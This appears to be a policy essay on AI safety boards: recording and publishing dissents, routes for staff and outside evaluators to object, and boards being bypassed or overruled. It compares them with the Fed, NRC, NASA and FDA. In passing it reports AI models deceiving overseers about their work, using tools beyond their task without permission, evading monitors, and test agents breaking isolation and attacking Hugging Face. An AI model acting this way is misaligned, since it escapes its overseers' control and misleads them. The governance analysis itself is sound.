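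A safety board could avoid confusion by recording members' support for a decision separately from their support for the reasons given. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it believed the safeguards were sufficient. A board member might have supported the release but disagreed with that statement, for example because they thought the safeguards were sufficient only for a few weeks of limited access. Judges do something similar when they write concurring opinions, which agree with a ruling but not with all of its reasoning.

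In July, at Fed chief Warsh's second meeting, three members voted to raise rates while the majority left them unchanged. Four members dissented at Paul Volcker's second meeting in 1979, according to Reuters' *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026), although its headline makes the July dissents sound nearly unprecedented. Jerome Powell had no dissents in his first ten meetings.

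By October the rate was 3.75% to 4%, a quarter point higher than in April. The committee had moved in the direction most of the year's dissenters favored, as Gerlach-Kristen's research would suggest, though one year is weak evidence. It then voted ten to two to hold the rate, with Hammack and Governor Lisa Cook dissenting in favor of another quarter-point rise. Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady as a governor and president dissent together*, reported that a governor and a regional president had not dissented on the same side since 1992.

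Outsiders learned more from Cook's vote than from Hammack's. Laura Ullrich, an economist formerly at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that Hammack's vote didn't surprise her because she had heard Hammack explain her views at a conference two weeks earlier. Cook's was more surprising, since she had never dissented before. Governors also used to vote against the chair only rarely, although Irwin (2026) noted in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that this custom had broken down since 2024.

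Publishing a vote also encourages people to guess at the voter's motives. Trump was trying to remove Cook at the time, so some people were bound to see her vote as political. In its announcement, the Fed said only that she preferred a higher rate. A paragraph of reasons, like those the Bank of England publishes, would at least give readers an argument to judge.

Some disagreement doesn't appear in the vote. Up to 19 Fed policymakers take part in the discussion at each meeting, but only 12 vote. When the Fed cut rates in December 2025, two voters opposed any cut. But in the anonymous forecasts from that meeting, six policymakers gave a right year-end rate that was higher than the one the committee had just chosen. Bloomberg Law's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) described how officials without a vote had signalled their opposition.

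Safety boards may also have people who speak but don't vote, such as observers and outside advisers. A board could record their views next to the vote without counting them as votes. This seems worth doing, since in Meade's figures officials without a vote spoke against Greenspan's proposals more often than those with one.

### What is different about an AI company?

Unlike a dissent about interest rates, a dissent about a hacking model might help someone commit a crime if it explains which tricks get past the safeguards. This is a reason to withhold those details, but the votes can still be published. OpenAI has published how often Astra refused harmful requests, and has admitted that the model could sometimes evade its monitors. A board member could therefore write "I am not satisfied that the monitors work" without telling attackers anything they couldn't read in the company's report.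 Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and a board could give the company similar time before publishing the details of a dissent.

Lawsuits are a harder problem. If a model causes harm after two board members warned against releasing it, the victims' lawyers will quote the warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. Managers would then have a reason to prefer members who don't put their concerns in writing, and members might word their warnings more vaguely. The Fed faces little of this risk because people usually can't sue it for choosing the wrong interest rate.

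Secrecy offers only limited protection, however. Courts can order companies to hand over internal records, and the chair of OpenAI's committee has already had to testify about its delays. US law bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, which lets its investigators write frankly. Lawmakers could reduce the risk to AI safety boards with a similar rule that covers their opinions but leaves the underlying test results available to victims. Without such a rule, a company's lawyers will probably want to read dissents before the board publishes them.

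Investors may also misread a close vote. In September 1979 the Fed's governors voted four to three to raise one of its interest rates. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, had a dependable majority for high rates, but many investors took the split as a sign that the increases were nearly over, and the price of gold jumped. Less than three weeks later, Volcker announced a much tougher policy. A 3–2 vote to release an AI model could similarly mislead customers if the two dissenters wanted only another week of tests. The board can reduce this risk by publishing what the minority wanted along with the count. If the company's shares trade publicly, the board should also give everyone the news at the same time.

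Rivals could learn from a dissent too, especially if the board holds back a model nobody outside the company knew about. The announcement would reveal that such a model is possible and that competitors have time to catch up. Companies sometimes disclose unreleased models anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra about four weeks before its release. Some of what rivals learn would also be useful to the public, since another company's board could check its own model for the same weakness.

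### Minority views without names

Meta's Oversight Board protects members who dissent by explaining their view without naming them. Its decisions usually omit how many members dissented. The board also keeps the names of each case's panel members secret, partly for their safety.

In April 2021, for example, Facebook's Oversight Board upheld the removal of a video that showed people in blackface as Zwarte Piet, a figure in a Dutch children's festival. The decision reported that a minority saw too little evidence linking the video to the harm that the removal was meant to prevent. Readers can judge whether the majority answered that objection. The board's decision the following month on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump also included the view of some members that suspended users should have to acknowledge their wrongdoing before they could return.

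Withholding members' names makes it harder for them to win a reputation by dissenting for show, and it spares them some pressure from the company. But it also prevents the public from noticing patterns, such as a member with business ties to the company always voting for release. Anonymity is also harder to maintain on a small board. The Oversight Board has around 20 members and doesn't disclose who sat on each panel. On a safety board of four or five, few people could have written a given dissent, and some would be easy to recognise by their expertise.

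### When to publish, and to whom

A board can find a middle ground between full disclosure and secrecy by choosing when to release votes and dissents, how much detail to include, and who sees them.

| Form of publication | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In full, with the decision | Users and other companies can act on a warning | Attackers can read it too, and members may soften it |
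| In full, after a delay | Outsiders can compare the warning with what happened | It comes too late to affect the release |
| With the decision, but redacted | The public sees the split and most of the reasons | The company may remove whatever embarrasses it |
| To a regulator only | Someone outside gets the full details at once | The public can't tell whether the regulator did anything |

A delay doesn't restore privacy completely. The Fed's members changed how they spoke in 1993 even though nobody would read the transcripts for five years. Five years would also be far too long for AI. Board records opened in late 2026 would cover decisions from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The delay would work better if it ended after an event, such as when the developer fixes the flaw or releases the next model, with a fixed limit in case the event never happens.

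The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that redaction can work on a dangerous subject. It publishes commissioners' written votes, often with several pages of reasons, but withholds details that could help someone attack a plant. Outsiders can read why Allison Macfarlane objected to its 2014 decision on fuel pools, for example. But the commission is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas an AI company would be redacting dissents about its own decisions. The dissenting member should therefore have to approve each redaction, and an outside office should be able to see the original.

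Reporting votes and dissents only to a regulator is the easiest option for a company to accept, but it relies on the regulator to act. Bank supervisors in the United States keep most of their findings confidential. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed disclosed that its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank and had been too slow to make it fix its problems. Depositors didn't know about those findings before the bank failed. For OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware are the obvious recipients, but California's agreement doesn't give its attorney general the right to see the committee's votes.

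These forms work best together. On the day of a release, a safety board could publish the vote count, what the minority wanted and a paragraph of reasons from each side, without names or any detail that would help an attacker. It could send the complete signed opinions to a regulator the same day. It could then publish the names and fuller opinions once staff have fixed any weakness the opinions describe, or after a year, whichever comes first. If the board holds back a model that the public doesn't know about, it could send the opinions to the regulator immediately and publish the vote count when the company announces or abandons the model.

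The board should keep its discussions and its members' sealed estimates private. Kevin Warsh, who later chaired the Fed, recommended a similar approach in his 2014 review of the Bank of England's practices. The Bank publishes no transcript of its policymakers' debates, but it later releases one of the session at which they explain their votes. Policymakers can therefore ask naive questions or change their minds during the debate, and the public can still hold them to their final positions.

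## How can staff and outside evaluators put a disagreement before the board?

Board members can't object to a danger they never hear about, and a part-time board such as OpenAI's gets most of its information from management's staff. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak will usually tell a manager, who decides whether to pass the concern on.

Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that 60% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones draw a serious objection from at least one employee. If the board hears about every objection, then hearing none lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 5%. If managers pass on only one objection in three, hearing none lowers it only to about 9%. Members who don't know how much managers leave out may be far more reassured by hearing no objections than they should be.

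A formal process can prevent this if the decision-makers receive the objection in the objector's own words and must answer it in writing. Three US government agencies have processes that nearly meet both conditions.

### Objecting to a draft at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one process for objections to a draft and another for objections to a settled position. Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, the employees who worked on it sign to show they agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* gives the example of a draft report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, which ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed.

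Someone who helped write or review a draft can instead file a non-concurrence, a written explanation of why they disagree. The NRC says it is meant to ensure that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered" before managers decide. The responsible manager has to respond in writing, and the objection stays on file with the document but doesn't block it.

Few people use the NRC's non-concurrence process. The agency had several thousand employees between 2007 and 2019, and its chart of yearly non-concurrences for that period only goes up to 25. A safety board that accepted written objections would therefore probably have few to read, though a low number could also mean that people are afraid to file.

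An AI company could easily copy this. OpenAI's rules for the Safety Advisory Group don't provide for a minority opinion, so a tester who thinks the Safeguards Report is too optimistic has no obvious place to record the objection. The company could let the tester attach a page to the report and require that it stay attached when the report goes to leadership and the committee.

### Objecting after the agency has decided

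The second process is the Differing Professional Opinion program, which is for people who disagree with an established NRC position on a technical, legal or policy issue. The NRC (2023) opens it to nearly all employees and contractors, but not to the commissioners or some of their assistants. The objector should first talk to a supervisor. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, the objector files a form with a program manager, who checks that the subject qualifies and helps assign the case to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region.

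A panel of employees who know the subject then reviews the objection. The objector has a say in who sits on the panel. The senior official reads the panel's report, makes a decision and must explain it to the objector. The NRC aims to finish the process within 135 business days, or about six months.

An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the NRC's executive director or, if the office in question reports directly to the commissioners, to the commission. The official who made the first decision must submit their views on the contested points. The NRC aims to complete an appeal within 77 business days, and the objector again receives a decision with reasons. When the process ends, the objector can ask the agency to publish the records, with redactions if necessary.

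Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both processes. In 2012 he filed a non-concurrence because he thought the NRC was letting the plant operate without properly accounting for new evidence about nearby earthquake faults. In July 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion, which the agency rejected in May 2014. It rejected his appeal that September. By then the Associated Press had reported on his objection, and the agency published the case file, so outsiders could read both his argument and the agency's answer.

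The two time targets add up to about ten months, which is far too slow for an AI release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model's hacking ability. The NRC has an exception that would suit a safety board better. If an objection seems to involve an immediate danger or bears directly on a decision pending before the commission, the program manager tells the commissioners and the executive director. In 2023 the agency also introduced a faster way to resolve some cases.

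The official who decides the case may also run the office that took the disputed position. The appeal partly makes up for this, but the objector has to argue with senior colleagues for months before reaching it.

NRC rules forbid reprisals, give employees paid time to prepare their case, and let a manager file on behalf of someone who wants to stay anonymous. But the agency has had trouble convincing staff that objecting is safe. Its inspector general audited the program in 2000, a special NRC panel evaluated it again in 2001, and in 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal and how it discourages people from raising concerns. In June 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) brought together former commissioners, senior leaders and staff to discuss the agency's culture, and improving the program was still on the agenda.

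The NRC can ask its inspector general how many people have alleged reprisal, how many of those allegations led to an investigation and how many proved true. An AI company could publish the same three numbers, but a count of zero allegations would be hard to interpret, because employees who expect reprisals may never object.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. NASA engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers turned down or cancelled their requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. *Columbia* broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

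The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and decide on any exceptions, but have no responsibility for a mission's schedule or cost. NASA eventually set up three such authorities, for engineering, safety, and health. They have their own funding and chain of command, so an engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe can go to a senior person whose job doesn't depend on launching on time.

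NASA also created a formal path for dissent. An employee who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or ask for a formal review. In a review, the two sides write a joint paper that lists the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. They present it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The manager records a decision, and the dissenter can keep appealing, up to NASA's administrator.

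The joint paper would be particularly useful to a safety board. Suppose an engineer thinks the company's monitors miss too many attacks and the head of the monitoring team disagrees. If they have to agree on the facts first, they may find that both accept a miss rate of 8% and differ only over whether that is tolerable. The board would then know that another test wouldn't help, and that it needs to decide whether its mandate allows a miss rate of 8%.

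In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still break off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. He accepted some risk to the shuttle, partly because a delay would have put more pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their opposition but didn't fight the decision further, because the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

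*Discovery* landed safely, though one safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right about the risk. He knew what his experts thought and publicly took responsibility for overruling them, whereas the managers of *Columbia*'s mission never read Rocha's email.

### An appeal inside the FDA

A written route for objections doesn't help much if the person at the top is already inclined to reject them. In 2016, the FDA was reviewing eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients lack the protein dystrophin. In one group of 12 boys, nearly a year of treatment raised average dystrophin from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%.

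The agency's reviewers thought this increase was too small to predict any benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, thought it was enough for accelerated approval, which lets patients have a drug while its maker gathers more evidence. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed her decision that July.

The FDA first tries to settle scientific disputes inside the center where they arise. If that fails, a scientist can appeal to an agency-wide board, which mainly checks whether the center gave the objection a fair hearing and then advises the commissioner. The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, chaired the board that heard Unger's case, and she criticized the evidence for the drug. But in September the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgment. The FDA approved eteplirsen three days later and published the memos from the dispute.

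The decision-makers had Unger's full argument, and Califf answered it in writing. Unger still lost, because the process left the decision with officials who could reasonably weigh the hopes of desperate families differently than he did. The published record was still useful to others. The following month Anthem, a large health insurer, declined to cover the drug because it considered the benefit unproven. A hospital deciding whether to use a new AI model could use a published objection in a similar way.

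The process doesn't show who was right. The FDA required another trial to confirm that eteplirsen worked, with results due in 2021, but the trial was still running at the deadline.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

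*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) gave more detail from Jain's interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model didn't follow its operators' instructions closely enough. It also showed more deception about what it had and hadn't done, and it used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Gangwar described the launch as cancelled and Beaumont described it as delayed, but both accounts left a later release possible.

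The researchers' concerns reached Jain, but little is known about what happened before or after that. The researchers may have reported a failed test in the ordinary way, or they may have had to argue with managers who wanted to launch. Public accounts also don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part.

Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but said that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

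The delay is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers can influence a release when senior managers agree with them. It provides little evidence of what would happen if managers disagreed with them, which is when an employee would need a route to the committee.

### What the law requires of AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report certain dangers anonymously. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting such dangers to the authorities or to certain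 people inside the company.

This comes closer to an unfiltered route than anything else in AI law, but it has three weaknesses for a release decision.

A quarterly report could easily reach the directors after the launch. An engineer who reported a problem with Astra in early August would have had no guarantee that a director would hear about it before the launch in early September.

It also covers a narrow range of concerns. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An engineer who just thinks that a test was too easy may not qualify, even though a board would want to know about that concern.

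The reports go to the developer's own directors, but OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation. The committee's chair isn't one of the developer's directors, so his right to see the reports comes from the agreement with California's attorney general, not from the act.

The European Union's whistleblower directive sets firmer deadlines. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is still too long for most release decisions.

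Company policies add other channels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework, and the company promises to investigate. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 let staff report violations anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and promised a way to take reports about that officer's conduct to a director. Both channels deal mainly with broken rules, so they may not help an employee who believes that the company has followed every rule but is still about to release a dangerous model.

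In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling on AI companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A month earlier, OpenAI had faced criticism for exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they disparaged the company. It dropped those terms, but people who had seen them had reason to doubt that the company wanted to hear objections.

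### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators risk less than employees when they raise a disagreement, because the company doesn't decide their promotions. Until recently, they depended heavily on what the company chose to show them and let them publish. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

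Companies promised wider access that September, and Anthropic was the first to provide it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The six-person team has company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic can, however, require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

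METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

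METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Readers know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

METR has also used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board told only that METR agreed about the risk would not know about this disagreement, which could affect what safeguards the next model needs.

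In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a previous Anthropic risk report. In the first, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The second took account of changes planned in response, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Publishing both let readers see what METR had objected to before the company responded.

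OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

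Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that it won't have that level of access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

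OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough.

Transluce's arrangement is the clearest public example of a way for an outside evaluator to reach an AI safety board without going through management. Redactions keep secrets from competitors, so the company has little reason to hide the redacted evidence from the committee's members, who aren't competitors. However, the terms that Transluce has published don't require the committee to reply to its findings or to read them before reviewing a release.

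Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

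That last condition matters for staff who disagree with their managers. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company's monitors failed during a training run. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm it and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it also makes outside evaluators a poor substitute for letting the engineer write to the committee.

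Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm, acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

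### Which routes reach the people who decide?

| Route | Do the deciders get the objection in full? | Must someone answer it in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Yes, with the draft | Yes, the responsible manager |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | Yes, on appeal | Yes, at each stage |
| NASA formal dissent | Yes, in a joint paper | Yes, at each level |
| FDA scientific dispute | Yes, on appeal | Yes |
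| California's law on AI companies | Directors do, but perhaps after the release | The company must update the employee |
| METR at Anthropic | Not clear for the board or the trust | No public requirement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, the committee gets the unredacted findings | No public requirement |

People who object are more likely to get an answer through the government routes, while the new arrangement between Transluce and OpenAI is unusually good at getting evidence to the committee. A safety board could combine these strengths without waiting for a new law. It could let any employee or embedded evaluator send it a two-page objection about a pending release, through a secretary who works for the board. Managers could add a reply but couldn't edit or withhold the original. One board member would answer before the vote, explaining whether the objection changed the board's view and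 why.

Short deadlines would keep objections from delaying every launch. Staff could have five working days to object after they see the final Safeguards Report, and the board could have another five to answer. The board would also need to accept late objections based on new evidence, since a model may first misbehave the night before release.

Anonymity is harder to arrange because if only three people worked on a test, managers will probably guess which of them complained. The secretary could combine several people's concerns or ask an outside evaluator to repeat the test, so that the objection no longer depends on one employee. An employee could also ask a manager they trust to file the objection for them, as the NRC allows.

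The board shouldn't automatically hold a model when someone objects. With the invented figures from earlier, an objection raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 25%, so three-quarters of the models that draw an objection would still be safe. The increased risk is a good reason for the board to read the two pages carefully, and sometimes for two members to call for a short hold and another test.

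## What happens when a board is bypassed, overruled or replaced?

A safety board can have a careful process for hearing objections and voting, and still have no effect on a release. The company may bypass the board by never bringing it the decision. Managers or a higher body may override the board by setting its decision aside. The people who appoint the board's members may also replace them.

### Releases that skipped the review

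Before OpenAI set up its present committee, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board reviewed new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it.

Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, described the episode at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), says OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

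Overriding a board requires somebody to decide that it is wrong, but a bypass can happen by accident. A product team may not realise that a small test in one country counts as a release, or may assume that a partner company has arranged the review.

In another case, a manager prevented a bypass. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need the board's review. When asked whether he had told the truth, she said no. Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she contacted Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and made sure the model went to the board anyway.

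Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If this was the model Murati described, the assumption was wrong, because that model did get a safety review. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show whose account of the reviews was right.

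Schizer's principle is sound either way. If 90% of models are safe, a company that skips every review will still usually release a safe model, and its managers may conclude that the reviews were unnecessary.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is harder to classify, because it happened during a test rather than a release. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline, mostly from what OpenAI and its researchers have disclosed. The agents began using an internal message board on 12 May, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.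 Its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on these tests.

Staff therefore made at least two decisions that a safety board might have wanted to make, letting the test continue in June and resuming testing in July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about either one. Its powers cover developing models as well as releasing them, so both decisions arguably fell within its remit. But if members mainly see a model shortly before launch, they won't hear about a decision to restart a test unless a rule requires someone to tell them.

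The committee is a natural choice to oversee OpenAI's investigation, but someone else should investigate what the committee itself knew.

### When the FDA overruled its advisers

A board that can only advise can be overruled, as happened when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021. The FDA's advisory panel wasn't persuaded that the drug worked, but the agency approved it because it reduced a brain protein called amyloid. An FDA official had earlier told the panel that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of a benefit.

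Panelists Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned within days. In his resignation letter, Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The FDA had acted within its powers, since its panels' votes don't bind it, and it published its reasons. The panelists were angry partly because the agency had changed the question after they had answered it. A safety board could face the same problem. Suppose it holds a model because the safeguards are too weak, and managers then release it on the ground that a rival has launched something equally dangerous. The board would have had no chance to consider that argument, which it might have accepted.

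Later events didn't fully vindicate either side. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, restricted coverage of aducanumab mostly to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation found the approval process "rife with irregularities", and the manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024. But two newer drugs that remove amyloid have modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. The FDA's theory about amyloid therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2021, although this doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

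The FDA follows its advisory panels more often when they favor approval. Joseph Daval and colleagues looked at votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved about 97% of the drugs and new uses that panels supported, and about a third of those they opposed. An AI company with a similar record would release about a third of the models its board wanted to hold. The FDA can defend its record more easily than a company could, because it has its own scientific reviewers and doesn't earn money from drug sales.

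An adviser who is overruled can do little except complain or resign. A board with binding power is in a stronger position in any single dispute, but managers and investors also have much more reason to care who sits on it.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had more power than most safety boards because it could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

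Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he discussed them with the independent directors, who asked him to collect supporting screenshots. On the first page of the document he prepared, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

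McCauley testified that she and others "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner gave an example in an interview, saying that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Both women voted to remove Altman, but their accounts agree about the problem: a part-time board has to rely on the chief executive for information, and this one had stopped believing him.

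On 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed their letter. Murati, who had her own complaints about Altman, supported his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

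The two sides also read the mission differently. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The mission is about benefiting all of humanity and doesn't specify whether OpenAI has to survive. Either reading is defensible, but the directors were arguing about it for what seems to have been the first time, with the staff about to walk out.

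OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety. It found that they had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the disputed safety reviews. The criticism of the process is easier to accept, since Sutskever himself testified that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

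The directors had the power to dismiss Altman but, as far as anyone knows, no agreed steps to take before using it. They could have asked an outside firm to check his statements, or told him that no model could launch until they had seen proof of its safety review. Today's committee has the advantage that it can halt a release without dismissing anyone.

### Boards at Google and Axon

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

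The council had virtually no power, so the problem was how its members were chosen. Google hadn't persuaded its own staff that the choice was fair. A safety board has a similar weakness if the company picks every member, because anyone who dislikes a decision can attack the appointments instead of the reasons for the decision. Letting several groups each choose some members would help, but members might then feel they represent the group that chose them.

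In May 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four to advise the company against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about the new plan, and nine members resigned.

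The resignations led Axon to pause the project, but they also effectively ended the board. Later that year, Axon replaced it with a council that comments on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". Resigning can therefore stop one decision, but it leaves members with no say in the next. It works best when many members leave together and their departure will make the news.

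### Fixed terms and removal for cause

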